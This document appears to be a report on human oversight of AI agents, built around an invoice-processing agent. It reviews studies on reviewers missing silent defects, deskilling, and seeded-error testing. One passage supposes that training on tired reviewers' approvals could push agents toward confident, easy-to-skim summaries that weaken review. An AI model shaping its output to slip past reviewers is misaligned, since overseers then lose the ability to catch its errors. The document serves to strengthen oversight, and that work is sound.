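The agent's own checks may not help, because they can contain the same mistake as the work. Suppose a supplier bills $2,500 for 100 boxes, delivers only 80, and sends a $500 credit note for the missing 20. An agent that ignores credit notes because it treats them as cancelled paperwork will pay $2,500 instead of $2,000. If it checks the payment by applying the same rule to the same documents, it will get $2,500 again and report that the totals agree.

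People are also poor at spotting a bad check. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers assertions written by AI. An assertion is a statement about what a program should do, such as "the balance is never negative". The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were about equally confident either way, and explanations in plain English did not help overall.

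### The silent-defect study

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work when nothing signals a problem. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks, and a coding agent wrote a single Python function for each task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in the work only after it passed automatic checks, and they were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

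The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each person received two pieces of correct code, two that were wrong but passed the checks (silent defects), and two that failed the checks and had a comment explaining the problem (visible failures).

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects with a recorded outcome (28 of 71). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 on the hardest task to 9 in 12 on the easiest, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged back-to-back classes in the same room as if they overlapped.

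In the easiest task, the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges. The function should have subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges, but it ignored both. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal it, because the code would return $50 instead of zero.

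Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards such a test:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did more than the required automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

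Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

People most often failed at deciding what to look for. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. When they examined a relevant risk, they fixed the defect 65% of the time. Giving everyone a list of risks might not raise the overall rate to 65%, though, because the people who thought of the right risk may also have been better programmers. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediates and 17% for beginners. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

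### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect, so it is close to a catch rate.

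People's confidence was almost useless as a guide to how effective their oversight was. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the invoice company asks clerks to mark the payments they are unsure about, most of the errors they miss may be in payments they didn't mark.

Visible behaviour was somewhat more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing a defect itself takes time, so requiring a minimum review time might only make people wait. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successful checks from failed ones.

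People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, showing clerks the errors they missed takes little effort and seems more promising than telling them to check more.

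### After a visible failure

On average, a visible failure made no difference to how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. But they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, and only 1 of 11 (9%) when they completed one correct task in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that a single success may be enough to restore people's trust. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the explanation doesn't fit the 9% very well, because if people's alertness had simply worn off, they should have gone back to catching about 39%. The result is a reason to test whether clerks relax after a success, but it is too weak to base a checking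 schedule on.

### Shortcuts that developers take

The participants were doing exercises for a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers restricted what agents could do, planned work with them and occasionally watched them, but talked most about reviewing the results.

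Many developers felt distant from code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code just to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one thing might also alter others, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

Some developers still read every line, particularly when the code had to fit into a larger system. Others relied on shortcuts, which have close equivalents in an invoice office:

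| Developer's shortcut | What a clerk might do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Accept payments because the rule for short deliveries looks right | The agent didn't follow the rule |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Accept a payment because the totals agree | No test includes a credit note |
| Skim the output or summary | Glance down the list of payments | One account number differs by a digit |
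| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Accept its treatment of foreign tax | Nobody checking the work knows the tax rules |

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. But if two invoice agents read the same incorrect delivery record, they will agree on the wrong payment.

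Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. They are right that exhaustive review is unrealistic, but the interviews don't show how often each shortcut lets an error through. Relying on tests is the easiest shortcut to improve. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests covered everything the product was supposed to do. In the silent-defect study, the defects got through because the automatic checks didn't cover all of that.

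The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who review longer runs may depend on shortcuts even more.

### The effort of checking

Reviewing an AI's work can be harder than it feels. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, regardless of code size or experience. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding.

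Fan and colleagues found more mixed results, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks, and the researchers compared three forms of AI assistance with no AI. AI reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue rose over the tasks. The effort of checking, which the researchers estimated from signs such as failed runs, rewriting, pauses and switching, statistically accounted for part of the rise. The experiment took place mostly in one session, so it can't show whether people would adapt.

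The studies may disagree about workload because they used different tasks. AI can take over some of the work of writing a program, but someone who needs to understand the program still has to do that themselves. An invoice clerk reviewing finished payments is more like someone trying to understand a program than someone writing one.

Companies shouldn't assume that the time an agent saves will go into checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers twice, found that the balance of their work shifted from creating code towards verifying it, but it did not find that they reviewed more code.

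### What to show a reviewer

A common proposal is to make automation transparent by showing people what it is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when they could see the activity of local automation, such as the controllers and protection devices on individual parts of the plant. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

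The invoice agent is more like the procedure automation because it carries out a sequence of steps. However, the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it appeared on screen, so it is unclear which mattered. The result is a reason to test a transparent display before relying on it.

Military research on transparent agents is similarly mixed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading model of what an agent should disclose. Greater transparency sometimes improved performance, but it had mostly weak or insignificant effects on workload and little or no effect on situation awareness. Experimenters also applied the model inconsistently, so it is hard to tell what worked. Hiding automation can be far worse, and Skraaning and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a failure of transparency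 because the developers deliberately hid an automatic flight-control function from pilots.

The evidence is better for showing people specific facts than for showing them an AI's reasoning. Specific facts helped people refuse unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-4's reasoning did not help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses. A reviewer probably gains more from a fact that would be different if the work were wrong than from the agent's explanation of why it is right.

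Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should explain what the passed checks prove and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested. They haven't tested such a display, but it would help at the stage where most of their participants went wrong. One participant spotted an untested requirement without help, noticing that the supplied example didn't cover whether capital letters mattered. When the participant tested this, the code failed.

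For the payment of $2,500, the clerk's screen could say:

- Amount matches the order: checked by a program.
- Bank account matches the last payment: checked by a program.
- Boxes received: no warehouse count found.
- Credit notes from this supplier: not checked.

The company should write this list of requirements itself, because an agent that misunderstands credit notes may leave them off the list. The full log should be available for investigating problems, but the clerk shouldn't have to search it to find out that nobody counted the boxes.

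### Proposals for interfaces and organisations

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but not sufficient. People rarely examine every detail, and explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust. A better interface also can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to build interfaces that make people think, and employers to organise the work so that people are able to do so.

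The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, oversimplified summaries that make later reviews worse. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

Their proposals fall into six groups. The last column draws on evidence from elsewhere, most of it from other kinds of work:

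| Group | Examples | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Decide before seeing the agent's answer; choose whether to see it; say what evidence would change your mind | Deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice in an online experiment about food |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related actions together; have programs check what needs no judgement | Automated review blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did |
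| Behavioural monitoring | Watch for shorter reviews or fewer disagreements; compare the agent's summary with its log | Longer reviews went with more defects fixed, but fixing them also takes time |
| Training and exercises | Do the task without AI; learn which errors to expect; learn to notice flagging attention | Experience of an aid's failures increased checking in a simulator |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Breaks reduced the decline in detection during long laboratory watches |
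| Role design | Choose qualified reviewers who don't benefit from approval; remove targets for volume | Better programmers fixed more silent defects; the studies here did not test incentives |

Most of the proposals adapt earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues describe two forms of monitoring as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They warn that monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their score. For example, a clerk with a target for evidence requests can meet it by opening documents without reading them.

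The paper doesn't test the proposals, alone or together, and calls for others to do so. Companies could sensibly start with the proposals that cost little and address a known weakness. Paying clerks by the number of invoices they approve rewards them for skipping checks, so a company can stop doing so without waiting for an experiment. It should have better evidence before analysing its clerks' fatigue.

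### A review procedure for the invoice agent

The company can do part of each review in advance by listing what could be wrong with each kind of invoice. The clerk then doesn't have to think of every risk on the fortieth invoice of the day.

| What could be wrong | Evidence independent of the agent | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has already paid | The bank's payment records | Search by supplier and amount, even if the invoice number differs |
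| The delivery was short, or the agent ignored a credit note | The warehouse's count; the supplier's monthly statement | An invoice and an equal credit note should leave nothing to pay |
| A fraudster changed the bank account | The supplier's phone number already on file | Ask the supplier to read out the account number |

For each flagged invoice, the clerk would then follow four steps:

1. Name what could be wrong with this payment, starting from the list and adding anything unusual. For the payment of $2,500, a credit note might be missing. "Check the invoice" is too vague to guide a test.
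2. Find evidence that the agent did not write or select. The supplier's statement shows a $500 credit that is missing from the agent's summary.
3. Test the requirement that the existing checks left out. In a test copy of the system that can't send money, the clerk enters a $100 invoice and a $100 credit note. If the agent proposes to pay $100, it is probably mishandling other credit notes too.
4. Decide whether to pay, hold the payment until someone finds the missing evidence, or stop the agent from using the rule and trace the other payments it affected.

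The third step makes sense when a problem could affect many invoices, since one test can reveal an error that the clerk would otherwise have to look for in each payment. An agent may handle the same case differently next time, so the company should save the test and repeat it regularly. It should also run all its saved tests after every correction, in case a change to how the agent handles credit notes, for example, has broken its search for duplicates.

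If this procedure doubles the average check from 3 minutes to 6, reviewing the 40 flagged invoices takes four hours a day instead of two and costs another $80 a day. The extra time pays for itself if the clerk catches one more $500 error about every six days, which means raising the catch rate on the 5 flagged errors a day by 3.2 percentage points. But a clerk who supervises two agents would spend the entire eight-hour day checking, so the company would need to assign one agent per clerk or hire more help.

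## Keeping the skills that checking needs

In the review procedure for the invoice agent, the clerk first names what could be wrong with a payment. A clerk who has processed thousands of invoices by hand can usually do this in seconds, but one who has only supervised the agent may never think of a missing credit note. A written list of risks covers only the problems that a colleague has already met.

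*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper about doctors who work with AI, separates skill loss, which it calls deskilling, from never-skilling, in which the AI does the work through which people would have acquired a skill. It also describes mis-skilling, which means learning the wrong thing from an AI's mistakes. And a clerk can have the skill but not use it on the day, because they trust the agent or are tired. These problems look alike in daily work, but there are ways to tell them apart:

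| Problem | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Used to do the work well, now struggles without the agent even when trying | Practice |
| Never acquired it | Has never done the work well alone | Teaching, with feedback |
| Learned it wrongly | Makes the same mistake as the agent | Examples that show the agent's mistake |
| Has it but doesn't use it | Does well in an announced test without the agent, badly in daily work | Shorter sessions, fewer notifications, deciding before seeing the agent's answer |

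One clerk can have several of these problems. A clerk who has processed domestic invoices for thirty years may be losing that skill while never learning foreign tax, which doesn't come up in domestic work.

### What happened to colonoscopy doctors

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

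Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

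The share of unaided procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed the same.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, nearly doubled to 1,382 in the second period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the adjustment.

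The fall was also uneven, with the rate dropping from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change for the men small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

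With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which was below their rate before they had the AI. Either their own searching had worsened by more than the AI helped, or the patients or the pace of work had changed. It isn't clear from the study which of these happened.

In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the AI was on, as if the doctors were waiting for it to mark something. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether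 the effect is real.

### Newer colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a trial with 13 Norwegian doctors. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

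| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't completely rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI never improved these doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

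Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. On this view, AI changes how people search while they have it, and the effect disappears after they stop using it. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. The doctors' unaided detection didn't decline, even though they kept using AI in the other rooms.

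Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer about twice as often without AI as with it. They suggest that the AI's markings draw attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the groups of patients probably differed. That is a reasonable answer, but the exchange shows that what people find can change even when the detection rate stays stable.

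The fall in the Polish study is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance, but a poor basis for predicting how much anyone's performance will decline. Sánchez likewise concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. If the fall was real, the doctors more likely still had the skill but used it less, because three months seems too short for people with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

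All of these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies themselves. An invoice clerk stops matching invoices when the agent takes over, so the clerk loses far more practice than the doctors did.

### Which skills fade

Airline pilots are closer to the clerk's position, because an autopilot does the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks.

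Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 1998 review which found that unused skills faded faster for mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than for physical ones. They also cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to treat a long career as proof of current ability.

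Checking an agent requires knowing which document settles a disputed delivery and noticing when the warehouse's own count is wrong. After two years, the clerk is more likely to have lost these skills than the ability to type in an invoice, which the clerk will probably still have.

Refreshers can slow the loss of skill. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank taught people to run a simulated industrial process, then tested them again after several kinds of refresher or none. People who practised the procedure as their refresher kept more of the skill than people who had no refresher. The participants were students and the gaps lasted weeks, so a company can't work out from these experiments how often to retrain staff who have gone years without doing the work.

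### Learning with an AI at hand

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Some could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code, which is the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and that difference could be due to chance.

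How developers used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Those who handed it the whole task learned little, while those who asked it to explain ideas or questioned it about the code it had written did much better. The developers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task and covered one library, so the experiment shows a slower start at learning that library, and the developers might have caught up later.

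The Norwegian trial's results were less worrying. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the trial did not establish whether they were better or worse after losing it than before they had it. They controlled the camera throughout, just as the more successful developers kept working on the code. A junior clerk who only approves an agent's finished payments does no comparable work, and could look productive for a year without learning to resolve a mismatch.

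### Why a better checker can leave people worse prepared

An organisation can let skills decline without being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses people and an automatic checker to find errors in work, and decides each period how much practice and training to pay for. At the invoice company, the checker would be the software that flags doubtful payments.

They measure how well the organisation can tell wrong work from right with a number called sensitivity. It is zero for someone who is guessing, and its square is a sum:

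sensitivity² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

In the illustration, people may wrongly flag 5% of correct work. The share of errors they detect is then the proportion of a standard bell curve below (sensitivity − 1.645). Basic evidence contributes 0.25 to sensitivity.

A strong checker contributes 16 to the sum. With human skill at 0.48, the sum is 16.73, which gives a sensitivity of 4.09 and a detection rate of 99.3%. Adding a full unit of skill raises detection only to 99.5%. A weak checker contributes 2.25, and the same extra unit then raises detection from 53% to 64%. So as the checker improves, each hour of training prevents fewer errors, and the organisation buys less training.

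The illustration compares organisations that have each adapted to a different checker over a long spell in which it worked:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker starts rebuilding its skills immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods. It also misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker, but during failures it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Each organisation in the table bears all the harm from the errors it misses, so the result doesn't depend on passing losses to someone else. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill.

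These percentages are simulated, and they assume that people and the checker supply the same kind of evidence. If skilled people instead get more out of a good checker than unskilled people do, a better checker may make training more valuable. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If the invoice company's software stops flagging changed bank accounts without alerting anyone, nobody will know to start rebuilding their checking skills.

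One remedy is to require people to keep enough skill to detect at least half the errors whenever the checker fails, which adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the strong checker. Another is to accept more false alarms while the checker is down. Flagging 20% of correct work instead of 5% raises the initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

More false alarms cost money, though. The invoice company would hold about 59 more correct payments a day, which costs $1,470 at $25 each, and would stop 2.3 more errors, worth $1,164. It would save money only if each mistaken hold cost less than about $20.

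### How large a reserve to keep

Training that begins after the checker fails can't help people with decisions they must make before the training ends. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve to cover that interval. For example, an organisation might need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of its skill each period, and get nothing from new training until four periods after the failure.

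| Periods since the failure | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts at the required level of 1 falls below it after one period. It has to start with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372 to still have 1 at period 3. The power is three, although training takes four periods, because people decide at period 0, before any skill has faded. By period 4, the reserve has shrunk to 0.9, and the new training has to supply the other 0.1.

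In general, the starting stock needed is the requirement divided by a power of the share that survives each period, where the exponent is the training time minus one. Faster training considerably reduces the reserve needed. If it took effect after two periods, a stock of 1.111 would be enough. If 20% faded each period and training still took four, the organisation would need 1.953. Training already under way and any practice people get by working without the checker also reduce the reserve needed. If the failure is sure to end before new training takes effect, the reserve has to last only until the failure ends.

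The same arithmetic gives a rough guide to staffing. Processing 400 invoices by hand takes 20 hours a day. If the company loses a tenth of its qualified staff time each month as people leave or change jobs, and a new clerk takes four months to train, it needs people who could supply about 27 hours a day when the agent stops, though they can do other work until then. This estimate covers only the number of people, not whether each of them can still recognise a bad invoice.

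### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines don't leave practice to the employer's judgement. Gan and Gan describe the US rules:

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days |
| After falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning | May not serve as a pilot on airline flights until current again |
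| Rare events | Yearly practice of specified abnormal events, in a simulator where needed | Not part of this rule |
| Test | Operating test every year | Not part of this rule |

The reactor rules are the better model for agent overseers because they combine ordinary work, practice with rare failures and a test. Someone can spend 56 hours a quarter in a control room where nothing goes wrong, so the shift rule alone would not maintain diagnostic skill. The landing rule has a similar gap. It ensures that pilots handle the aircraft, but Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble working out what was going on than with handling the aircraft.

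A practice rule also needs records of how often people practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. None of the research that Gan and Gan cite shows that seven shifts or three landings is the right minimum, and they propose basing the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch.

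### Practice for people who oversee agents

The invoice company could adapt these rules in several ways:

| Option | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases | Each clerk resolves 20 mismatched invoices a month without the agent, at 12 minutes each | $160 a month per clerk | Few rare errors turn up |
| Simulation | Two four-hour exercises a year with past frauds and an agent failure | $320 a year per clerk, plus preparation | Invented cases may be too tidy |
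| Rotation | Clerks take turns processing 20 partial deliveries a day by hand | $40 a day | Skills fade between turns |
| Protected training | For 60 working days, a new clerk processes 40 invoices a day by hand, at 6 minutes each | $9,600 per new clerk | The saving from the agent comes later |

Unaided work needs feedback to keep skills up. After the AI arrived in the Polish centres, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. If the fall was real, doing that many unaided did not prevent it. The clerk should therefore write down an answer before seeing the agent's, and a colleague should settle the cases where the two differ. Because 20 exact matches would mainly give the clerk practice in typing, the cases chosen for this exercise should be mismatches.

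Simulation is the only safe way to practise catching a $250,000 fraud. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in real work, so it makes sense to combine them with rotation. Through rotation, a clerk who phones the warehouse about real partial deliveries also gets to know the people there.

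Training juniors is by far the most expensive option. It costs as much as 19 uncaught errors, so a manager under pressure will want to skip it. A company that hires one new clerk every two years would pay about $400 a month. It can make the training more useful by letting new clerks ask the agent why a rule exists, but letting them ask what to do with an invoice only after they have recorded their own decision. New clerks should not approve payments alone until they have shown that they can find the main kinds of error without help. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend something similar for trainee doctors, with regular sessions without AI and structured assessments of competence.

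Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. A company could then tell whether its practice is working. A clerk who falls below the minimum could do as reactor operators do and work alongside a colleague for a few days before approving payments alone again.

### Skills that are no longer worth keeping

Some skills are not worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) gives an example from the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

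The story is a fair warning against preserving every old skill, but those patients needed surgeons who could open an abdomen until the technology improved. Chehade also said that people had to work towards the solution. Before a company drops a skill, it should ask what will do the job instead, which errors only a skilled person would catch, and what happens if nobody can catch them.

| Skill | Errors only a skilled person would catch | Fallback | Decision |
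|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up an invoice | None | A simple program | Let it go |
| Finding duplicates | A few disguised ones, such as one job billed under two descriptions | A search by supplier and amount | Keep it in one or two people |
| Confirming a new bank account | Few, if staff always call the number on file | Written instructions that anyone can follow | Keep the instructions |
| Resolving partial deliveries and credit notes | A plausible but wrong explanation from the agent | Hold the payment and ask an accountant | Keep it in every clerk who approves payments |
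| Judging whether a consultant did the work | An invoice for work that never happened | The manager who ordered the work | Keep it with that manager |

Delaying decisions is often a better fallback than using a second AI, which may make the same mistake as the agent. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay its decisions or bring in outside experts soon enough. Most suppliers can wait a week to be paid. If only 20 of a company's 400 daily payments are urgent, one clerk can process those by hand in an hour while the company repairs the agent. But about 1,900 unpaid invoices will have built up after a week, so the company also needs to know who will process them if the repair takes longer.

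## Testing whether the oversight works

A company that keeps its clerks in practice still doesn't know whether they catch the agent's errors. Its monthly report might show that they reviewed 800 flagged invoices, completed two days of training and rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 5, but those figures could be the same whether they stopped every bad payment or none. In the studies described earlier, testers answered every prompt but approved most of the dangerous commands, physicians trained in AI were still susceptible to planted errors, and programmers were mostly confident about code whose defects they had missed.

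To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which invoices were wrong. The company can plant errors in the live work (called seeded errors), have a second person recheck real decisions, and switch the agent off to see how people manage without it. Seeded errors give the most data for the least work.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and they may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software merges a recorded image of a threat into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag needs a search. The system then records a hit or a miss and gives the screener feedback, which they almost never get from real threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must stop screening until they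 complete more training and pass an image test.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies had reported rates between about 80% and 90%. The researchers had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of the images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic because the threat sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

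Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the screeners would probably catch fewer than 88% of real ones. Hit rates are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test.

Most of the poor images showed threats projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners found fault with 65% of these, but only 8% of those projected into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, while keeping some threats in trays so that screeners continue to look there. An invoice company should likewise plant most errors where they look natural, but put a few in plain invoices from familiar suppliers.

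### Planting errors in the invoice work

The error in a seeded invoice should resemble a real past one, with the names and amounts changed, and the rest of the invoice must be correct. Gan and Gan point out that seeding measures only how well people detect the kinds of error planted, so the company has to choose the kinds it most needs to catch.

The company also has to choose where to plant the errors. Planting an error in the invoice before it arrives tests the whole arrangement, since the agent may catch it and the clerk may never see it. To test the clerk alone, the company has to put the error into the finished proposal on the clerk's screen. The two tests can give very different results. If the software flags 5 of 8 errors and the clerk catches 75% of those, the company stops only 47% of all the errors.

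A projected bomb can't explode, but an agent can pay a seeded invoice. The company therefore needs several safeguards:

1. Block the payment outside the agent. The payment system should refuse every invoice number on a list of seeds, whatever the agent or the clerk decides.
2. Use a bank account that the company owns as the "fraudster's" account, so that the money comes back if the block fails.
3. Keep the list away from the clerks and the agent. Someone outside the accounts team should hold it, with a deputy who can reach it during absences.
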